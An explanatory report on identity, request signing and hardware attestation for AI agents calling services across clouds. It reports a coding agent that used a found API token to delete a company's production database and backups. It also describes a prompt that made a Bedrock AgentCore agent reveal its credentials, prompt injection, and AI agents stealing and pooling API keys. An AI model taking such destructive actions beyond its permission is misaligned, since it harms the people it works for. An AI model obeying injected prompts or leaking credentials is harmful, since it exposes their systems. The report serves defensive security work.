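# Cryptographic identity and provenance for AI agents across clouds: what attestation can and cannot establish

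## What must a receiving system know about an agent's request?

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until a task ends. Companies run such agents in the cloud, on computers they rent in someone else's data centre, and the agents increasingly send requests to systems that other companies own. Cryptographic identity and provenance techniques let the owner of such a system check which program sent a request, what software that program was running, and which person or organisation authorised it to ask. Engineers built most of these techniques before AI agents existed, for ordinary programs that call one another, and standards bodies are now working out how far they apply to agents.

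That work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards institute, includes among its open questions how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents. The answer depends on what the receiving system has to decide, so it helps to consider a concrete decision.

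### One order, three companies

Ana works at Firm A. She tells the firm's purchasing agent, which runs on cloud 1, to order 400 bearings for at most 5,000 euros. The agent passes her words and some context to a language model, and the model outputs a proposal to call a sourcing agent that Provider B runs on cloud 2. The purchasing agent then sends B's agent the part number, the quantity and the price limit. B's agent uses a separate model, perhaps from a different vendor, compares offers and picks Supplier C. It then calls C's ordering interface, the address at which C accepts orders from other programs, with an order for 400 bearings at 4,720 euros, to be delivered and invoiced to Firm A.

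C is the receiver, and its system must decide whether to act on the request. It gets a connection from an address in cloud 2, the text of the order, and any credentials B's agent attached. The request is supposedly made on the authority of Ana, the principal, who is two hops away. The purchasing agent and the two models have no contact with C.

If one company ran everything, an engineer could check the logs at both ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls that case "singular governance" and warns that once agents cross company boundaries, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. C cannot open B's logs, let alone A's, so it has to rely on evidence that comes with the order or that it can request from someone it already trusts.

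### Keys, signatures and tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. The common hash function SHA-256 turns input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the order produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Signing combines the private key with a hash of the message. Verifying uses the message, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. A valid signature means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not identify the signer or show how they obtained the key.

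In a certificate, an issuer signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name until a given date. C can check this only if it already has the issuer's public key from a reliable source. A JSON Web Token (JWT) can do a similar job in a format that fits inside a web request. It contains fields such as the issuer, subject, intended recipient and expiry time, plus the issuer's signature. Some JWTs also contain the holder's public key, but many do not, and this difference matters much more than the choice between a certificate and a token.

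A token with no key in it is normally a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The issuer's signature prevents forgery but not theft. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) point out in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* that somebody could steal such a token and reuse it elsewhere. If the token contains a public key, C can require proof of possession, which is a fresh signature made with the matching private key over something specific to this exchange. A thief who copied only the token cannot produce that signature.

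Mutual TLS applies the same idea to a whole connection. In TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, usually only the server presents a certificate and shows that it controls the key. Mutual TLS requires the caller to do so too. The caller proves this only to the other end of the connection, which may be a gateway in front of C's ordering system.

A workload is a running instance of software that needs its own identity, and an agent is one kind of workload. A trust domain is the set of workloads whose identities one issuer vouches for. Firm A, Provider B and Supplier C each have at least one trust domain. Two identifiers that differ only in their trust domain refer to different entities, so "sourcing-agent" under B's issuer is unrelated to "sourcing-agent" under an impostor's issuer. C has to decide in advance whose issuers it accepts, and for which names.

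Finally, authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. C may be certain that the caller is B's sourcing agent and still refuse the order, because that agent only has permission to read the price list.

### Seven questions about one request

With that vocabulary, C's problem splits into separate questions:

1. Which key signed this request?
2. Which workload holds that key?
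3. Which software and configuration does the workload run?
4. Which model chose the action?
5. Which principal authorised it?
6. Does the action lie within that authority?
7. Is the action what the principal wanted?

Other work divides the problem into fewer parts. Reddy and Ritz (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, ask two questions, "who is the caller, and can the caller be trusted?", where trust refers to the state of the caller's platform and key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four identities that people tend to confuse: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated authority. The finer division is useful because a receiving system can have a true answer to any one of the seven questions and a false answer to the next.

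A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent named in the certificate sent the request. An intruder could copy the sourcing agent's private key from a badly protected backup at Provider B and sign an order from a rented machine on another continent. The signature would verify, and the certificate would name the sourcing agent, which had no part in the order. Keeping keys in dedicated hardware makes copying them harder. But *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on applying existing standards to agents, treats such hardware as an optional improvement, so C can't assume that B has it.

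Suppose the key is where it should be and the genuine sourcing agent is calling, but overnight B's engineers released a version with a bug that removes the price limit. The agent's name, issuer and key are the same as yesterday even though its code has changed. An attacker can create the same situation deliberately. Reddy and Ritz describe a workload that has a valid identity and proves possession of its key while running in a compromised environment.

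Verifying an agent's software doesn't establish which model it uses either. The agent program calls the model as a separate service, sending context and receiving text. Suppose B's code and configuration exactly match the published version, and the configuration gives a model provider's network address. If the provider put a different model behind that address last week, B's code and configuration would still match. The nearest thing to an identity document for a model is the model card, a published description of its training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

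Alternatively, the model may be the expected one, but a colleague may have typed the instruction at Ana's unlocked laptop. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a similar hypothetical from the travel trade. A traveller named Sarah gives her household assistant the login to her frequent flyer account so that it can watch fares, and one night the assistant redeems 120,000 miles. Her husband may have asked about a trip, or an intruder may have taken over the account. The airline's records show the redemption but not who wanted it. The example comes from an event held by Indicio, a company that sells identity credentials, but airlines do face this problem and have responded in opposite ways. United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, while Delta lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible.

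Even if C knows that Ana is the principal, it also needs to know the limits of what she permitted. If C knows that her limit is 5,000 euros, it can easily tell that an order for 5,600 exceeds it. It is harder for C to detect a violation when the agent orders for 3,000 euros from C and for 3,000 from a competitor, because the total exceeds the limit but C sees only its own order.

Last, the order for 4,720 euros may be within every limit and have Ana's authority but still be for the wrong bearings. The model may have misread the part number, or it may have followed an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, which is known as prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues write that an agent with valid credentials and a fresh proof of possession can act outside its mandate the moment after authentication. Kasselman and colleagues use the word "mission" for the task a person sets, typically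 in ordinary language, and leave its translation into permissions out of scope. "At most 5,000 euros" translates easily into a rule that a machine can check, but "the bearings that fit our conveyor" mostly doesn't. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same complaint about the identity layer being built for agents on the web, which will let a site identify who is making a request but not determine whether to allow it.

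A bad answer to one question also doesn't imply a bad answer to another. An order signed with a stolen key could, by luck, be exactly what Ana wanted. C does not need all seven answers for every request. For a price enquiry, it may need to know only the workload, or nothing at all, while for a large order on credit it will need to know the principal and the limit. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo described a baseline at an industry conference of identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing the delegation. A receiver could meet that baseline and still know nothing about the software or the model.

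### Two senses of "attestation"

The question about software is where the word "attestation" comes in, and people use it for two quite different things.

Attestation in the narrower sense, called remote attestation, means signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of what software a machine loaded. The machine hashes the code as it loads, and a key inside the hardware signs the result. The current WIMSE architecture draft by Salowey and colleagues uses the word only in this sense, for the process of generating and evaluating such evidence.

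In the looser sense, attestation is a platform's statement about a workload it hosts. SPIRE, a widely used program for issuing workload credentials, does what its documentation and users call "workload attestation". Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE as looking up properties of the process that asks for a credential, such as its user account on the machine, the hash of its container image (the packaged file from which it started) and the cloud's own records about the machine. SPIRE issues the credential if these match what an administrator registered. None of these checks needs special hardware. The standards writers have also moved between the two senses. IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2025), an earlier version of the same draft, defined attestation as the function through which a task "verifies the identity of a separate Workload", with a note to align the definition with the hardware-evidence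 standards later.

Both kinds of statement can contain a hash of the software, but they differ in who could make a false one. Anyone who controls cloud 2's operating system can make it report that the sourcing agent started from the approved image when it actually started from something else. With hardware evidence, C relies on the processor's maker and on the secrecy of a key inside the chip. Kasselman and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with a broader term, "posture assessment", for any check of a workload and its surroundings before it gets a credential. The term covers both hardware evidence and an operator's bare assertion.

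### What a shared API key leaves out

Many agents now give a receiver none of this. They send an API key, a long random string that a service gives a customer for its programs to include in every request. Suppose C gave Provider B one key, and B copied it into all forty of its agents.

C looks up the string and finds B's account, which identifies whom to bill and what the account may do, but little else. The request is unsigned, and the caller could be any of the forty agents or a former employee with a copy of the string. C also can't determine which software or model made the request. Ana and Firm A appear only as text in the order, where B's agent could have entered anything. C can enforce the spending limit on B's account, but not Ana's limit of 5,000 euros. A separate key for each agent would narrow down the caller, as long as nobody copies the keys, but would still not show who gave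 the order.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. The keys are bearer artefacts that are not cryptographically bound to a holder. They do not convey identity, typically stay valid for a long time, and are awkward to replace.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in a single call that took nine seconds. It had found a locally stored API token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface carried it out as it would have carried out a command from a person or an automated build. The token was genuine and belonged to the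 customer, not stolen by an outsider, and Railway had no way to tell that an agent was using it. An identity for the agent would have let Railway set a rule for its requests, but Railway would still have had to set one. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the credential as a root token, and a well-identified agent with root-level permission can still delete a database.

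How common such keys are is harder to say than the headlines suggest.

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for the vendor Strata | over 285 | 44% rely on static API keys for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for the vendor Aembit | 228 | 43% rely on shared or generic service accounts; 31% say agents sometimes run under a human's identity |
| Gravitee, a vendor | over 1,600 | 46% authenticate agents with shared API keys |

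The figures come from Strata (2026), from Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) and Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) on the Aembit survey, and from Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* on Gravitee's. They measure three different things, though they appear to agree, and companies with something to sell paid for all of them. The Aembit survey is also the source of the often-repeated claim that 68% of organisations "can't clearly distinguish" agent activity from human activity, which is the wording in the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Security Point Break gives the wording as cannot "very clearly" distinguish, which is a weaker finding because respondents who can usually tell the two apart might well choose that answer. Even if we discount the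 figures heavily, shared and borrowed credentials are clearly ordinary practice.

NIST argued in an August 2026 blog post that agents need their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It emphasized fields such as finance and health, where it must be possible to show afterwards who made a request, so that the responsible party cannot deny it.

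## How does workload identity show which workload is calling from another cloud?

A workload identity system gives each running program its own credential, so Provider B's forty agents no longer share one key. But when B launches a new copy of its sourcing agent, that copy has no secret it can use to prove its identity. If B's engineers put a secret in the program's files, anyone who can read the files can copy it. So a system that already has information about the program, such as the operating system or the cloud platform, has to confirm the program's identity when it first requests a credential.

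SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open specification for workload credentials, and SPIRE implements it. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain and a path, as in `spiffe://provider-b.example/sourcing-agent`. Anyone could type this identifier, so Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have a credential that cryptographically ties the identifier to that agent.

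### How SPIRE issues a credential

SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys for B's trust domain, and a helper process on each machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent. An administrator first registers a rule at the server that assigns an identifier to processes with certain properties on certain machines, and SPIRE then applies the rule automatically.

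1. **Node check.** The helper shows the server which machine it is on. On AWS, it can send a description of the machine that AWS has signed. On Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across a cluster of machines, it can send a token from the cluster, and the server asks the cluster to confirm it.
2. **Workload check.** The sourcing agent connects to the helper over a channel that works only inside the machine, and it presents no credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end. On Kubernetes it also looks up the process's pod (the group of containers it runs in) and the pod's service account, which is the name under which the pod gets permissions.
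3. **Issue.** If the properties match the rule, the server signs a certificate that ties the SPIFFE identifier to a new public key. The helper hands the certificate and the private key to the sourcing agent.
4. **Renewal.** The certificate lasts an hour by default. The helper replaces it about halfway through, with a new key each time.

*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from two Huawei engineers, describes nearly the same sequence. In this version the agent creates its own key pair and signs the credential request, so the private key need not pass through a helper.

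The credential is evidence only of what the issuer checked. If B's administrator registered the sourcing agent by its Kubernetes service account, the certificate shows only that the cluster listed the calling process under that account when SPIRE checked. Anyone at B with permission to start pods under that account can run different software and receive the same identity.

| What the administrator registered | What the credential asserts | What would still pass |
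|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes service account | The cluster listed the process's pod under this account | Different code in a pod under the same account |
| Hash of the container image | The platform reported that the container started from this image | Changed settings, or code that the program downloaded after starting |
| User account on the machine | The process ran as this user | Any other program that the user started |

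C sees none of this in an ordinary SPIFFE certificate, which shows the name, issuer, key and expiry time. C would have to ask B for the rest. It can't infer the method from the format either, because other products issue the same kind of credential. Teleport's *Deploying tbot with Workload Identity on AWS*, for example, explains how to get SPIFFE-compatible credentials from Teleport's software.

Whether a thief could use a stolen SPIFFE credential depends on its format. Kasselman and colleagues list three. The certificate and a newer token format both contain a public key, so the receiver can require proof that the caller holds the matching private key. The third, the JWT-SVID, is a short-lived bearer token, which a thief could use until it expires.

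They treat each renewal as a chance to check the workload and its surroundings again. An issuer could refuse to renew, or give a poorly protected machine a credential that lasts minutes instead of hours. B often doesn't need a separate system for cancelling credentials, since it can stop renewing them and wait for them to expire. But nobody repeats the check between renewals. If an intruder takes over the sourcing agent five minutes after it gets a one-hour certificate, the certificate stays valid for the other 55 minutes. Some drafts put hardware evidence in the credential, so C would know more about the check, but this would not by itself add checks between renewals.

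### Signing each request

The sourcing agent can use its certificate to open a mutual TLS connection and show C which key it controls. This works well when the two programs connect directly, but they seldom do across company boundaries. C probably has a gateway in front of its ordering system. The gateway ends the agent's TLS connection, reads the order, and opens a second connection to the ordering system, with itself as the caller. It can add a line naming the original caller, but the ordering system must then trust the gateway to name the caller correctly. If B also sends outgoing traffic through a proxy that ends TLS sessions, even C's gateway doesn't receive the agent's certificate.

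The WIMSE group at the IETF, an internet standards body, deals with this by putting the identity in the request. The agent's issuer gives it a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a JWT that contains the agent's identifier, an expiry time and its public key. Because the WIT isn't a bearer token, it can safely pass through gateways. To use it, the agent must also prove that it holds the matching private key, which it can do in two ways.

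One is a Workload Proof Token (WPT), a second, very short-lived JWT that the agent signs itself for a particular request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the WPT contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the WIT. The hash prevents anyone from pairing the proof with another workload's WIT. The unique number lets C reject a reused WPT, if C stores each number until the token expires. The WPT can also contain hashes of other tokens, such as one that describes the transaction. It also works outside the web, in message queues such as Kafka.

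None of the listed fields is a hash of the order, so a faulty or hostile gateway could change the quantity from 400 bearings to 4,000 and the proof token would still verify.

The second method, HTTP Message Signatures, protects the contents. The agent lists certain parts of the web request and signs them together. The WIMSE profile makes some of them compulsory. In our example they would work like this:

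| Part of the request | In B's order | Change that the signature would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | Turning a request to read data into one that creates an order, or the reverse |
| Request target | `/orders?currency=EUR` | Sending the order to another function, or changing the currency |
| Content digest | A hash of the order text | A different quantity, price or delivery address |
| Workload Identity Token | The sourcing agent's WIT | Attaching another workload's identity |
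| Authority, if the sender chooses to cover it | `orders.supplier-c.example` | Relaying the request to another server |

The signature covers the content digest, a header that contains a hash of the order. C therefore has to verify the signature, then hash the order it received and compare the result with the hash in the header. Software that skips the comparison will accept an altered order as long as the signature is valid.

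The last row is easy to overlook. The request target normally contains only the path and query, and Kasselman and colleagues warn that the server's name needs to be signed separately. Otherwise, someone who obtained the signed order could send it to a different supplier that uses the same ordering software and paths.

Unlike mutual TLS, request signatures are not tied to the connection. Anyone who can record a signed order can send it again, and C might ship 800 bearings in total. The usual defences are to give each request a short lifetime, a named recipient and a unique number. An honest gateway that rewrites the path for routine reasons will also break the signature.

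AWS has long used a separate signature for each request within its own cloud. Zuplo's *AWS IAM (SigV4) authentication for MCP servers*, a vendor's guide to connecting agents to tools, explains that the agent uses its existing AWS role's credentials to sign each request, including a hash of its body, and therefore doesn't need a separate token. But the scheme uses the same secret to create and check a signature, so AWS has to check it, and the tool behind AWS receives only the caller's name. A supplier on another cloud couldn't verify such a signature itself and would need a scheme that uses public keys.

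### Accepting an issuer from another cloud

C first needs the public keys of B's issuer. In SPIFFE federation, each trust domain publishes its current keys at a known address and the other domain fetches them regularly, so B can replace its keys without contacting C. The initial setup is the sensitive part, because C must learn the right address, and which trust domain it belongs to, from a source it trusts, such as the contract with B. C must also accept B's keys only for names in B's domain. Otherwise, B's issuer could sign a certificate in the name of Firm A's purchasing agent, and C would accept it.

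Companies that don't run SPIRE can use workload identity federation, in which the cloud provider issues the identity token. AWS added outbound federation in November 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon IAM enables identity federation to external services using JSON Web Tokens* (2025), a workload can exchange its AWS credentials for a signed, short-lived JWT and present it to another cloud or an outside service. The recipient checks the token against AWS's public keys and needs no stored password.

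Zuplo's *Upstream AWS Federated Auth Policy* describes how AWS authenticates a program calling from outside AWS. The program presents a token from its own issuer. AWS checks the token against a policy that the customer wrote, which names the trusted issuer and requires a particular subject and audience. If the token matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for one role, valid for between 15 minutes and 12 hours.

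All three conditions are necessary. If the policy checked only the issuer, any of that issuer's workloads could take on the role. If it left out the audience, another supplier that had received a token from B's agent could replay that token at C.

The exchange can also lose information about which agent made the call. Zuplo's policy names the new session "zuplo-gateway" in AWS's logs by default. Unless the customer changes that name, it is the same for every agent behind the gateway.

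When both companies are on AWS, a caller in one account can reach an agent in the other only if the receiver's policy and a policy attached to the caller's own role both allow it. Across clouds, no common platform enforces the caller-side permission. B can still refuse to issue tokens intended for C, but once B issues one, only C's rules apply.

### One token, decoded

C therefore relies heavily on its allowlist, the list of issuers it accepts, to establish which workload is calling. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) shows the extent of this reliance. It proposes how a platform that hosts agents for many customers could vouch for those agents to outside services. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is personal and explicitly exploratory, and doesn't represent the company's position. Most of its sections are still placeholders, but its example token is complete.

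The draft is meant to stop all of a customer's agents from sharing one credential. They end up sharing because customers create agents for each chat channel, code repository or project, and the person who creates one usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use. Carleton's remedy builds on OAuth, a common framework in which an authorisation server issues access tokens for a service. The platform signs a JWT for the agent. The agent presents it to the service's authorisation server, the only component that needs new code, and gets back an ordinary access token.

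Here is what the example JWT contains:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `acme.agents.platform.example` | The issuer that the platform runs for one customer, Acme |
| `sub` | an identifier ending in `agent/7f3d9a2e` | The agent; the platform may never reassign this identifier |
| `aud` | the authorisation server and its token address | The intended recipient |
| `iat`, `exp` | 1785271680, 1785271980 | Issued on 28 July 2026 at 20:48 UTC, expires at 20:53 |
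| `jti` | a long random string | A unique number for this token |
| `name` | Support Triage Agent | A display name, which may change |
| `namespace`, `groups`, `roles` | `acme/support`, `support-eng`, `responder` | The agent's place in Acme's organisation |
| `ctx` | a channel number | The setting in which the agent works |

The authorisation server can itself check that the signature matches a key of an issuer on its allowlist, that the token is meant for this server, and that the token's five-minute lifetime hasn't ended. It relies on the platform for everything else, including whether agent 7f3d9a2e exists and belongs to the support group. The draft requires the server to accept agent identifiers it has never seen before, because agents are created and removed too quickly to be registered in advance.

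Whoever controls the issuer's signing key can therefore invent an agent and put it in any group. This makes the platform the root of trust, the party whose honesty and security everything else depends on. Carleton lists this among the security issues still to be written up.

The receiver keeps some control because its administrator decides which permissions each property grants. If "responder" only allows an agent to read support tickets, a forged responder can do nothing more. The draft also requires a separate issuer for each customer. With a shared issuer, C's software would have to identify the customer from the token's other fields every time, and one mistake would let Acme's agent into another customer's account. Separate issuers give less protection if someone breaks into the platform, which may well keep all the signing keys in the same place.

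The token in the example contains no public key, so it is a bearer token, and the draft leaves proof of possession as an open item. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing tokens for it, but the agent keeps whatever access it has until its last tokens expire. That could take up to 65 minutes if access tokens last an hour. The token also doesn't identify Ana, because the draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf.

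### What counts as one agent?

Carleton's draft builds on one by Kasselman and colleagues, which uses the name Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, for all the functions involved in giving agents identities and permissions. One product or several could perform these functions, and each depends on the ones below it. Identifiers are at the bottom, followed by credentials, their issue and renewal, authentication, and authorisation, with monitoring, policy and compliance around them. Every agent gets exactly one identifier. The WIMSE group has since adopted the Kasselman draft, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group version had replaced it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is not yet a standard, and any of it may still change.

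The case for treating agents as ordinary workloads is that companies already run workload identity systems at scale, and separate systems for agents would probably repeat old mistakes. But SPIRE distinguishes processes, because the operating system does, while an "agent" may mean a set of instructions, a customer's copy or a single task. Suppose B runs one server program that does the sourcing for 200 customers, each with its own instructions and memory. SPIRE issues one identity for the whole process, so C can't tell Firm A's sourcing from anyone else's. B could start a separate process for each customer, with some overhead. Or it could let the server program issue identities to the agents inside it, as Carleton's platform does, but then C relies on that program to keep them apart.

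Cloud providers are moving towards finer identities. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports on a December 2026 preview from AWS that distinguishes agents sharing the same AWS role (a named set of permissions that programs can take on). Customers can write access rules for a single agent and find its actions in AWS's logs. For services outside AWS, the agent can present a JWT or a certificate in SPIFFE format. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* describes a related product, IAM for Agents, which AWS presented at its annual conference. It is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, agents are meant to use this identity instead of, for example, an employee's permissions.

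That would fix the weakness of the shared role, but mostly for customers inside AWS. The preview supports only two AWS services, Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore. AWS bases the identities on "attestation information" from the service that runs the workload, which is attestation only in the looser sense. AWS also doesn't automatically pass the identity to C. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes the AgentCore identity as a stable anchor for an agent that may use roles, OAuth tokens or plain API keys to reach other services. If the sourcing agent uses an API key at C, C still receives only the key.

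### Callers the receiver has never met

The methods so far require C and B to make arrangements beforehand, which a public website can't do with every agent that visits. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, covers this case. An agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address and signs the agent's requests using HTTP Message Signatures. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. If C also had a public shop, it could distinguish requests sent by B's service from those sent by a scraper using B's name.

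The protocol identifies the operator, which may have a million users. Biometric Update points out that the protocol does not establish whether the user authorised a given action. The signature may not cover the action either. The early drafts required it to cover the website's name and a validity period, but not the contents of the request, which the WIMSE profile does require.

Sites that use Web Bot Auth tend to combine it with other signals. Seon, a fraud prevention company, checks signatures when an agent supports them, and also looks at signals such as the device, network address and past behaviour. A business can then approve low-risk requests and ask for more proof on the rest. Seon says it can also identify agents that don't declare themselves, but it infers this from patterns, which are much weaker evidence than a signature.

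### When the issuer or the credential fails

If an intruder obtains the signing key of B's issuer, no check at C will help. The intruder can issue a certificate for the sourcing agent without running the agent or going through SPIRE's inspection of machines and processes. C can limit the damage by restricting what B's agents may do, and it can remove B's issuer from its list, though that also shuts out the genuine agents. A break-in on a single machine exposes the keys of the workloads on that machine, but it is less serious because SPIRE's server gives each helper only the identities that an administrator registered for it.

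Ni and Liu propose adding a second approval. The agent's owner, the person or organisation responsible for it, signs the request for a credential, and the credential then names both the agent and the owner. This makes it harder for a stray program to get an identity unnoticed, but it also gives attackers new targets. If the owner's system approves requests for many machines, an attacker who takes it over can forge approvals for any agent on those machines. When a person instead approves requests on their own computer, a rogue agent may persuade them to approve. The identity server checks the owner's signature, so a compromised server could presumably skip the check.

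Credentials are stolen much more often than issuers' keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that, according to Amazon, attackers used AI agents in October and November 2026 to collect API keys from exposed AI applications. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which was used to run the language models for the next round of theft. Keys that work for anyone and last for months are easy to pool. The pool would have been far less valuable if it had held credentials that expire within the hour and require a private key.

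Short lifetimes and signatures do not fully protect credentials. In October 2026, SC Media reported that researchers at Zenity Labs had found a way to make an agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, reveal its temporary credentials with a single prompt. The default role had far too many permissions, so the credentials also gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations with users.

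These were temporary credentials of the kind AWS workloads use to sign each request. Neither the expiry nor the signing stopped the attack, because the attacker obtained the signing secret itself and could use it until it expired. A service that received a request from the attacker would have found a valid signature from the right role. That signature would have shown that AWS had issued the credential to the agent's workload, but not that the agent was calling.

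Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to credentials, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. The AgentCore case suggests that keeping credentials out of the model's context isn't enough. The program around the model had access to them, and the model could get that program to fetch things. If the key had been in hardware that never releases it, the attacker couldn't have stolen it, but could perhaps still have made the agent send requests with it.

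A second set of AgentCore flaws, which the security company BeyondTrust published in September 2026, had a similar outcome but a different cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that errors in a programming kit let outsiders run commands inside the isolated environment where agents execute code. The isolation held, but if the customer had attached a role to the environment, it contained temporary credentials that the researchers could read. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker's activity could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs. AWS's first fix was incomplete, and a later version closed the remaining hole.

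Separate identities for each agent would have made both cases easier to clean up, since each log entry would identify one agent and an administrator could revoke that agent's access without affecting the others. What a thief can do with stolen credentials depends on the identity's permissions. Zenity reported the first flaw in December 2025, and AWS had closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

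## How does remote attestation show which software is running?

The sourcing agent's certificate can stay the same while its code changes. Remote attestation can reveal such a change because its evidence comes from hardware instead of cloud 2's operating system. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from its host computer. The processor computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement.

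A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Many virtual machines share one physical machine under a control program called the hypervisor, which on cloud 2 belongs to the cloud operator. Normally the hypervisor can read and change everything inside its virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and protects it from the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk on AMD's version of the technology, assumes that the cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor or alter the virtual machine's initial contents. AMD's design relies on the provider only for availability, so the operator of cloud 2 can refuse to run B's agent but shouldn't be able to swap the agent's code without C finding out.

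### Roles and routes

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation, RFC 9334, is usually known by the abbreviation RATS. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work among these roles:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The virtual machine with B's sourcing agent, and the AMD chip under it |
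| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A checking service that C trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | C |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | AMD |
| Reference value provider | States the measurements of approved software | B, or an auditor who has examined B's software |

One organisation can hold several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. If cloud 2's operator runs the verifier, C must again rely on the operator's word. C could run the verifier itself, but evidence is complicated and differs between chips. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, call it unrealistic to expect every receiver to appraise evidence.

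Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, B's agent sends its evidence to the verifier before it contacts C. The verifier returns a signed result, which the agent attaches to its requests to C and other suppliers, as a traveller shows the same passport at several borders. In the background-check model, the agent gives the evidence to C, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back. An employer does something similar when it asks a university to confirm an applicant's degree.

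The passport route takes less work because one appraisal covers many orders, but the result may be out of date by the time C sees it. A background check gives C a current result, but C has to wait for it, and if the verifier is down, C must either refuse the order or accept it unchecked. A background check also sends the evidence through C, and details such as firmware versions would help an attacker choose an exploit.

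With either route, C still has to decide what the agent may do after a good result. It might answer price enquiries from any agent on genuine hardware but accept orders only from agents running a particular version of B's software.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose B has built an image containing firmware for the virtual machine, a Linux kernel and a small file system with the agent program. When cloud 2 starts the machine, the hypervisor loads the initial contents into memory, one page at a time. AMD's security processor, a separate processor on the same chip, takes each page and updates a running value called the launch digest. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified:

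`new digest = hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata)`

The sign `‖` means that the values are joined end to end. Other systems use the same operation, called "extend", on registers that hold the measurements of successive components:

`R₀ = 0`  
`Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)`

If m₁ is the hash of the firmware, m₂ of the kernel and m₃ of the agent program, the register ends up as R₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If an attacker substitutes an altered kernel, the register holds a different value, R₂′, after the second step. To get back to R₃, the attacker would need an input x for which H(R₂′ ‖ x) = R₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Loading the same components in another order also gives a different result.

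It also matters that software is measured before it runs. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a read-only startup program measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel before starting that. A malicious kernel is therefore recorded before it runs.

The launch digest covers only what the hypervisor loaded before the machine started. On AWS's SEV-SNP machines, for example, it identifies the initial boot code but doesn't automatically cover a program that the machine later reads from its disk. B therefore has to extend the chain to its agent. Secret Network, whose product runs applications in confidential virtual machines, measures the kernel, the root file system and the file that lists the application's containers. We'll assume that B's measurement covers the agent program similarly.

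The digest can omit even some of the initial memory. The hypervisor supplies a table of the processor's features, but the digest leaves out the table's contents, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. AMD's firmware checks the values instead.

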